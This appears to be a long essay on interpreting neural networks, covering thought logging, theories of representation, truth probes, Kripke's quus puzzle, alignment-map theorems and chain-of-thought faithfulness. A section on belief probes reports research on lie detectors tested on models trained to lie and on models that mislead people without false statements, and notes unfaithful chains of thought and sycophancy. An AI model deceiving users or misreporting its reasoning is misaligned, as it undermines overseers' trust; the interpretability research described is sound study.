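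Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records a network's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. A list of active concepts, by contrast, might contain only "queen" and "winning". No log could be complete, because anyone who believes one statement arguably also believes that either it or any other statement is true, so Chalmers would record only active or important attitudes. Ideally, the log would also show which earlier attitudes led to each later one.

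### How far current methods get

According to Chalmers, four existing methods each provide part of what a log needs. Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a network stores a fact. They enter "The Eiffel Tower is in", scramble the activations for the tower's name so that the network no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations at different places to see where doing so brings back the answer. They can then edit the weights at that place so that the network answers "Rome". The edited network also recommends flying to Rome to see the tower. But it does not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", although a system that believed the tower was in Rome probably would.

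Probes can detect whole propositions in a network's activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that test, for instance, whether the activations encode that a chest contains a key. Normally researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and they need to know the right answers to do so. Later researchers trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together these can detect that Greg lives in Italy, although nobody trained a probe for that fact.

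Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. But the units for "Australia" and "hot" can both be active without the network representing that Australia is hot. Some units may not stand for concepts at all. One was active when Claude was being sycophantic, and a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

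A chain of thought already consists of sentences and can mention goals and probabilities, but it may be false or leave out important steps. Chalmers concludes that no current method logs thoughts both broadly and reliably. Current methods are particularly weak at logging goals. Researchers can train a probe for a belief about a chessboard by checking the board, but they have no comparable way to check a network's goals.

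### Solving for beliefs and desires

In the 1970s, philosophers worked on a version of this problem that they called radical interpretation. The task is to work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of the three beforehand.

Donald Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, such as which sentences a speaker accepts and when. But what people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe. If a speaker of an unknown language utters a sentence under a clear sky, the sentence might mean that the sky is clear, or that it is raining, in which case the speaker is wrong. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, at least on obvious matters, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. The interpreter also assumes that people are rational enough to generally do what they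 think will get them what they want.

David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about a person, including everything in the brain. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should also attribute to the person the mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence and training. Chalmers's version for AI starts from a network's weights, activations, training history and surroundings.

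Suppose a language model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Davidson's interpreter could ask it further questions, such as where the Australian parliament meets. Lewis's interpreter could also check whether the training data often contained the same mistake. If it did, a false belief would be a plausible explanation. If it did not, and the activations still encoded Canberra as the capital, the model might be playing a character or trying to mislead.

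Daniel Dennett gave a simpler procedure, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer can predict this way that a chess program will protect its queen, without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, so there is no further question of whether it really has them.

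In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now called Blockhead, that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. If the table were good enough, an interpreter restricted to behaviour would have to attribute to the machine the same beliefs as a person who gave the same replies. Lewis's interpreter, who also knows the physical facts, could see that the machine's replies come from a table.

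In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that behaviour gives too little evidence to identify a language model's beliefs. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which event would pay them a dollar if it happened. But a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. This argument was stronger when models mostly answered questions. Models now also carry out long tasks with software tools, so there is much more behaviour to interpret. Still, anyone who has a model's weights has good reason to examine its internals as well.

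### What makes a state about one thing

Interpretation assigns beliefs to a whole system, whereas theories of content explain what makes a single internal state about one thing rather than another. These theories disagree about what a well-known example represents, the pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers associate with the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the pattern responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. Other bridges could activate it weakly. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

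Informational theories say that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that, if this is correct, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But a pattern of activation that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge carries information about both the bridge and sentences that mention it. A simple informational theory also has trouble explaining how a state can be mistaken. If the Brooklyn Bridge sometimes activates the pattern, the pattern may just mean "the Golden Gate Bridge or sometimes the Brooklyn Bridge", in which case it is never wrong.

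According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function. Evolution preserved hearts because they pump blood, so pumping is a heart's function even when it fails. Training also preserves whatever improves a network's performance, so it could give internal states functions too. If the pattern's function is to detect the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it for another bridge is an error. But training rewarded Claude, at least at first, for predicting text, so the pattern's function might instead be to detect passages where certain words are likely to come next. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether language models represent real things or only properties of words.

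According to inferential theories, a state's content depends on its connections to other states. Claude's pattern would be about the bridge because it leads to conclusions such as "it is in San Francisco" and "it opened in 1937". This approach works well for abstract concepts such as addition, which have no typical appearance to detect. But if someone edited the weights so that the pattern led to "it is in Los Angeles", a defender of the theory would need to explain whether Claude now had a false belief about the same bridge or a concept of a different one.

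The table shows what simple versions of these theories, and the intentional stance, imply about two cases.

| Approach | The Brooklyn Bridge weakly activates the pattern | Researchers force the pattern on during an unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The pattern may be partly about other bridges | It carries no information about the text, because it is active whatever the text says |
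| Teleological | An error, if its function is to detect the Golden Gate Bridge | It still represents the bridge, wrongly |
| Inferential | It depends on which conclusions follow | It represents the bridge if the usual conclusions follow |
| Intentional stance | No verdict on a single pattern | Claude believes it is the bridge, if assuming so predicts its replies best |

Chalmers says that few philosophers now expect information or use alone to give a complete theory. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several meanings open. Combined theories are increasingly common. Nicholas Shea, for example, holds that a representation has a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that a system can exploit, and that it helps the system perform a task that natural selection or learning has stabilised.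 Other philosophers doubt that any set of facts could single out one meaning.

### Turning the theories into tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions that many philosophical theories of representation share and describes an experiment to test for each. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

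A probe tests the first condition. Let Z be the property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let h be the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows them. No probe can do better on average than this observer, so a probe's average error is an upper limit on H(Z | h). If Z is equally likely to be singular or plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's average error on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry about 0.8 bits or more of information about Z.

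This test is easy to pass. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some of this information may only be left over from earlier processing.

To test whether a network uses information about a property Z, researchers alter the activations until probe readings for Z become uncertain but those for other properties stay the same. If the network uses that information, its output should get worse in a way that fits what was removed. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Without information about grammatical number, it should choose each about half the time. If it switched to "was", that would not show that it had been using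 the information.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". If BERT classifies it as ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that BERT has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher can change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

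In practice, nobody can hold every other property constant, because there are too many to probe. Harding treats the tests as ideals that experiments approach to different degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the general approach but drops the third condition. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because this makes the claims less general.

### Looking for beliefs

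To find beliefs, researchers have to look for a state that marks statements as true or false and that the network relies on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two ways of finding such a state in Meta's LLaMA 30b.

They first trained probes on statements that people had labelled true or false, about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. A probe of the last layer was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of its training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on negated facts only to 52.6%. The probes had apparently learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the training data, such as being true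 and containing no negation.

The other method needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p and q that make this quantity small:

(1 - p - q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term of the loss pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. The hope is that only a probe that has found truth will achieve a low loss. But a probe can also reach zero loss by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. Accuracy across training runs was between 50% and 57%.

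Adding more logical constraints would help only a little. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes this consistency check as well as "true" does, and so does "true" combined with any other property.

Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast very well by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions or use them when he buys shares.

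In their later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, what researchers read from the state is mostly true. This is a version of the principle of charity.
- Coherence: the state treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same answer when someone rewords a statement, and works for combinations of statements.
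- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces text.

The two failed methods show why neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wording. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement because a model might represent truth in a piecemeal way that researchers could not easily read.

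Researchers could test whether a model uses a belief by shifting its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking it what to take outside in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably relying on that belief. Harder cases require some knowledge of the model's goals, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

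More recent work has not removed these difficulties. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and proposes a probe with more than two categories. *Did you lie?* tests lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie for the study. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models following a prompt to lie. The paper also found that most earlier test models did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. The problem is circular, because checking a lie detector requires another way of knowing what the model believes. For its own models, the paper uses the chain of thought as part of the evidence. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger,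 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask more broadly whether anything inside language models counts as understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as Claude does with the bridge. It understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised cases with one general procedure.

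Their main example of the second level is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Othello is a demanding test because one move can flip many discs. Researchers used probes to detect the state of the board from simple directions in the model's activations. The probes did badly when trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but identified the state of nearly every square when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours". When researchers changed the activations to flip or erase a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

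A sceptic might reply that someone could also read the jet stream from the numbers in a climate model, which does not understand jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple format and uses it to choose moves. That use is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, like a map of the board, but they warn that probing may produce some of this pattern.

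Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can combine understanding with shallow tricks, though they do not claim that models understand things as people do. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. They therefore conclude that researchers should ask which mechanism is handling a particular task.

### Whether belief and desire are too crude

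Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire belong to a rough everyday theory of the mind, which a mature science may replace. Their objection seems even stronger for machines, which are so unlike people. For example, the edited network places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but only when a prompt starts with the tower. Saying that the network believes the tower is in Rome does not predict its answers well, and neither does saying that it lacks this belief.

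Chalmers accepts that the categories may need to change. He proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", which could include map-like states that no sentence captures and would not require a mind. On this view, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another one. He can therefore set aside the objection that AI systems cannot believe anything because they are not conscious. He compares a model whose answers change with the wording of a question to a person who only half believes something.

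Another objection to explaining a network by its attitudes is that its weights and activations already predict everything it does. Chalmers replies that an explanation in terms of weights and activations, like the complete trace of a computation, would be hard to follow, give no reasons, and miss what different cases have in common. He doesn't think attitudes give the only good explanation, or always the best one for prediction.

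Another problem is that beliefs may depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. People there would mean something different by "water" even if they were internally identical to us. If the same is true of networks, knowing all of a network's weights would not be enough to determine what it believes. Chalmers suggests taking the environment into account, or describing the belief as being about "the clear liquid around here".

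Chalmers's willingness to revise the categories is reasonable, since scientists often keep a useful concept after correcting it. But if researchers could redefine belief after every failure, no result would count against the claim that networks have beliefs. Chalmers does set one limit, because he thinks it is probably part of what belief and desire are that a system tends to do what it believes will get it what it wants. Researchers can test this by changing a state that supposedly holds a belief. If the network's actions did not then shift as they would expect given its goals, they would have reason to stop calling that state a belief.

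## Whether the mathematics settles what a state means

Even if researchers knew exactly what caused a state inside a network and everything the state caused, they would still have to say what it means. Some philosophers argue that no list of such causal facts could settle its meaning, and computer scientists have recently proved theorems about neural networks that support part of the philosophers' argument.

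### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

If the person meant quus, the right answer to 68 + 57 was 5. Plus and quus agree on every sum the person had done before, so we can't tell from past use which one the person meant. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person makes "plus" stand for addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the challenge covers the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words, so it also bears on states inside a network.

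Suppose three networks learn from all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56 and get every sum right. Given 68 + 57, they output 125, 5 and 119 respectively. The training examples fit all three networks equally well, but anyone who has a network's weights can compute its answer for any pair it can take in, including pairs that nobody will ever enter.

The weights don't determine which of these answers are mistakes. The network that answered 5 was wrong if it was adding, but right if it was computing quus. Even 119 is the correct value of some function, namely the one its network computes. We can call 119 a mistake only by comparing the network with a standard such as addition, and the weights don't specify a standard.

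Many philosophers have answered Kripke by appealing to dispositions, which are facts about what a person would say in every possible case. A network's weights give its dispositions exactly. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If whatever someone would answer is what they mean, a person who always forgets to carry is correctly computing something else rather than adding badly. In *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo describes the underlying objection as the claim that dispositions are descriptive while meaning is normative. What people mean by "plus" bears on what they ought to answer, while a disposition concerns only what they will answer. Guardo adds that neither Kripke nor his followers had spelled this argument out in full.

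In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to tests of language models. They gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with correct steps, so most of its right answers were poor evidence that it had applied the rule. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence about meaning. A tired bookkeeper who makes a mistake in a long column is still adding, and a model with a perfect score up to 35 digits might be computing a version of quus that differs from addition at 36 digits.

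The same difficulty arises when researchers test a proposed algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a network that nearly always follows an algorithm for judging whether two things are the same, but treats one pair of different things as the same. The network seems to misrepresent that pair. However, a second algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. The second algorithm also scores higher on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). To say that the network misrepresents the pair, researchers have to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits the network slightly less well.

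### A rock that computes

Hilary Putnam raised a more general problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite-state automaton, which is a device with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a traffic light, which is a simple automaton, goes from green to amber to red and back to green in four seconds. In that time, a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, no two exactly alike, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. If "green" means r₁ or r₄, "amber" means r₂ and "red" means r₃, then the rock has gone through the traffic light's sequence.

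The same trick works for any sequence of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If going through the right computation were enough to have a mind, rocks and walls would have minds too. Putnam, who had helped found the computational view of the mind, used this argument against it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses it to deny that a system could be conscious merely because someone can interpret it as computing.

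Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because his labels describe only what did happen, while implementing a computation also requires that the system would have done the right thing in other cases. The controller of a traffic light would have behaved differently if a pedestrian had pressed the button, but the labels imply nothing about what the rock would have done. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies, which must produce 9 for 3 × 3 and must also be such that other inputs would have produced the right answers. Chalmers further required that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

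Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argued that, over a limited time, any open system goes through the same series of states as a program does during one run. He thought this was enough to trouble computational theories of mind, since it is unclear why events that never happen should affect whether a system is conscious. For explaining a network, though, Chalmers's condition is the right one, because researchers want to know what the network would have done with a different input, which they can test with an interchange intervention.

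But his condition does not always narrow the options to one computation. Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* discusses systems that implement several automata at once. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the device computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If medium also counts as 1, it computes OR, because it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions are correct for every combination of inputs. Which one an engineer should use depends on what the rest of the machine does with a medium voltage, or on what the device is for.

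### Matching any network to any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a result about neural networks that resembles Putnam's but that Chalmers's reply does not refute. Under five assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task if researchers may use alignment maps of any complexity. Every interchange intervention then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

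| Assumption | What it requires | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could in principle number all the possible inputs | Yes, for text and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certainly true of language models with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | It can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice |
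| Matching order | The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order | Probably, for a large network and a reasonable algorithm |
| Success at the task | The network gives the same answers as the algorithm | Usually, since researchers seldom explain a network that fails |

The network that adds three digits shows why the theorem is plausible. Even if the network adds a and b first, by the theorem there is a map that makes it appear to add b and c first. With a from the base (1, 2, 3) and b + c from the source (4, 6, 9), that algorithm gives 1 + 15 = 16. The source's activations retain all the information about its digits, so a complicated enough map can in effect do the addition b + c = 15 itself, instead of the network. Some activations make the later layers output 16, and the map can be built to supply them.

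Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a training procedure could find such maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout training. The test sentences were ones such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Their most flexible maps were small neural networks.

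Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with a flexible map, untrained, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score at every stage, including before training began. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training went on. In a separate experiment, a small randomly initialised network that compared pairs of objects scored over 80%.

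A perfect score from a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but they scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data.

The dilemma in the title is about which maps to allow. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, which only rotate, stretch or combine directions, but these may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way. Flexible maps can find such information but can also find algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

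### Parasite features

Linear maps turned out to be less safe than they seemed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose the new neuron is -2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction in the same layer is -1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" gives (-2, -1), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (2, -1). If a researcher takes the "man" vector and replaces only its component along the diagonal between the two directions with that of the "woman" vector, the result is (0, 1), and the model chooses "are". The verb changes because the diagonal links the gender neuron, which has no effect on the output,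 to a direction that does. This makes the model appear to use gender to decide whether a verb is plural. The paper calls this a parasite feature and proves that linear maps can produce one whenever a layer has two suitable directions and the inputs are far enough apart.

Real models contain them too. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and a natural guess is that it records whether to carry a 1. If so, copying that record from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations, the usual maps in distributed alignment search, found no carry that behaved this way. A slightly more flexible linear map did much better, using only two dimensions of the activations. But deleting those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions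 left it at about 99.1%.

The model therefore hardly seems to use this "carry" when it adds, although other parts may have made up for the loss. Even if a probe could read the carry from these dimensions and a swap changed the answer as predicted, the explanation would still be wrong about how the model normally works.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a computer to list their possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR from simpler operations in many ways, such as checking for "A or B, and not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The researchers counted 56 formulas that would fit in such a network.

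They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they tested every circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations, finding an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in all. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different alignment maps.

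Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These are undercounts, because the search left out the largest circuits. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to learn several operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Many of the explanations presumably differ only by a connection or two, so the totals exaggerate how many substantially different ones there are. But two different algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that the tests don't identify a single algorithm.

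In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B gives the right output, and the two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't decide between them. But if X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test, so some of the ambiguity comes from running too few tests.

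Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several faithful circuits for one task with little overlap between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts but the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The choice of circuit would matter little if this were the general pattern, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make during an analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

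The features that researchers extract from networks also vary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this, and also that the other features have little effect individually and that many respond to superficial details of the text. Together, these other features tend to span the same small regions of activation space in each run. They are like different pairs of axes drawn on the same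 sheet of paper, so a name for one of them describes the choice of axes as well as the paper.

### Ways to narrow the choice

In discussing Wittgenstein, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* points out that a list of underlying facts does not determine any meanings without a principle connecting the two. Otherwise, people could pair them up "in any old way". The same is true of alignment maps. There are several proposals for what the connecting principle should be.

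The most common proposal is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The theorem shows that some restriction is necessary, but not which one. Whether networks store information linearly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of small networks that stored sequences non-linearly, but of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored that way. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further safeguards, such as giving each variable its own part of the network and changing several variables at once. It says that these reduce the problem but do not remove it.

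Another proposal is to prefer the shortest explanation, since quus takes longer to define than plus. Comparing lengths is a mathematical task once a language is fixed, but preferring the shorter explanation is a judgement about what makes a good explanation. In the XOR networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different account. Geiger and colleagues are more hopeful because there is evidence that training favours solutions with short descriptions, which would make a short algorithm more likely to be the one the network learned. This is a good reason to expect addition rather than quus before seeing a network's answer to 68 + 57. It helps less once the network has answered 5, because the question is then whether that answer was wrong.

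That question is easier to answer with facts from outside the network. Suppose the rules of a game award 5 points whenever either of two numbers is 57 or more, and otherwise award their sum. A network that keeps score in this game is right to output 5 for 68 and 57, but an identical network in a shop's cash register is wrong to do so. Since the networks are identical, the difference must come from their histories or uses. This fits teleological theories of content, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) lists design alongside learning as a possible source of content.

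Training data would not always be enough, since sums of numbers below 57 fit both functions. Kripke's solution was to look at the community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can correct and justify what someone does. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements, and that a shared practice doesn't explain what enables a model to continue correctly. The cash register belongs to such a practice, because a customer can complain about the bill. People can check these facts without a theorem, but the claim that they determine what a state means is philosophical.

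A final option is to accept several explanations as correct. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with forces, or with either of two formulations based on energy, and get the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) presents a similar view of features, in which researchers can use them for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. Accepting several explanations is also a judgement about what explanations are for, and it is reasonable as long as they agree about everything that matters to the person using them.

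Two algorithms that fit a network today may imply different things about what it will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, but they don't think the map explains much unless it also helps to predict new behaviour. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Predictions like these can rule out many rival explanations, but they can't distinguish quus from "addition with mistakes", because both descriptions predict exactly the same outputs.

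## Reading the reasoning a model writes down

To find out whether a person is adding or computing quus, we would normally just ask them. Asking is easy with language models, because most of them write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is the simplest non-formal account of a network's reasoning. It needs no alignment map, and anyone can read it. But the text can give excellent reasons for an answer without describing how the model produced it.

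### Reasons and causes

"Why did you say that?" can be a request for a justification or for a cause. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing the claim in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than giving an empirical description of that person. Suppose a pupil writes that 91 is not prime and explains that 7 × 13 = 91. The justification would be just as good if the pupil had copied the answer from a neighbour and noticed the factors afterwards. A teacher who checks it can find out whether the answer is right, but not how the pupil got it.

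Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. Many philosophers at the time thought that giving a person's reasons had nothing to do with citing causes. Davidson objected that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man who wants to get fit might take the stairs only because a colleague he dislikes is waiting for the lift. Both reasons make sense of what he did, but only his wish to avoid the colleague caused him to do it.

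He later noticed that even this is not quite enough. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His reason caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason, because it worked through his nerves rather than through a decision.

A chain of thought that contains a valid proof justifies its conclusion, and a user who only wants a correct answer may need nothing more. The written reasons explain the model only if they also meet Davidson's condition.

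### What people say about their own reasons

People often fail this test too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made a difference.

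Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice do not observe its cause but rely on shared ideas about what makes a choice reasonable. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often guessed the same reasons the participants gave. A language model is trained on an enormous number of human explanations, so it could learn to produce plausible reasons without any access to its own computation.

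The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud while solving a problem can give good evidence of what they are attending to, even if their later explanations are unreliable. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to the shoppers' answers, because the model writes it before it answers.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

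In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of its own arithmetic with the circuit that did the arithmetic. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 = 95. The researchers replaced its feed-forward steps with transcoder features and traced how the features influenced each other in producing the answer.

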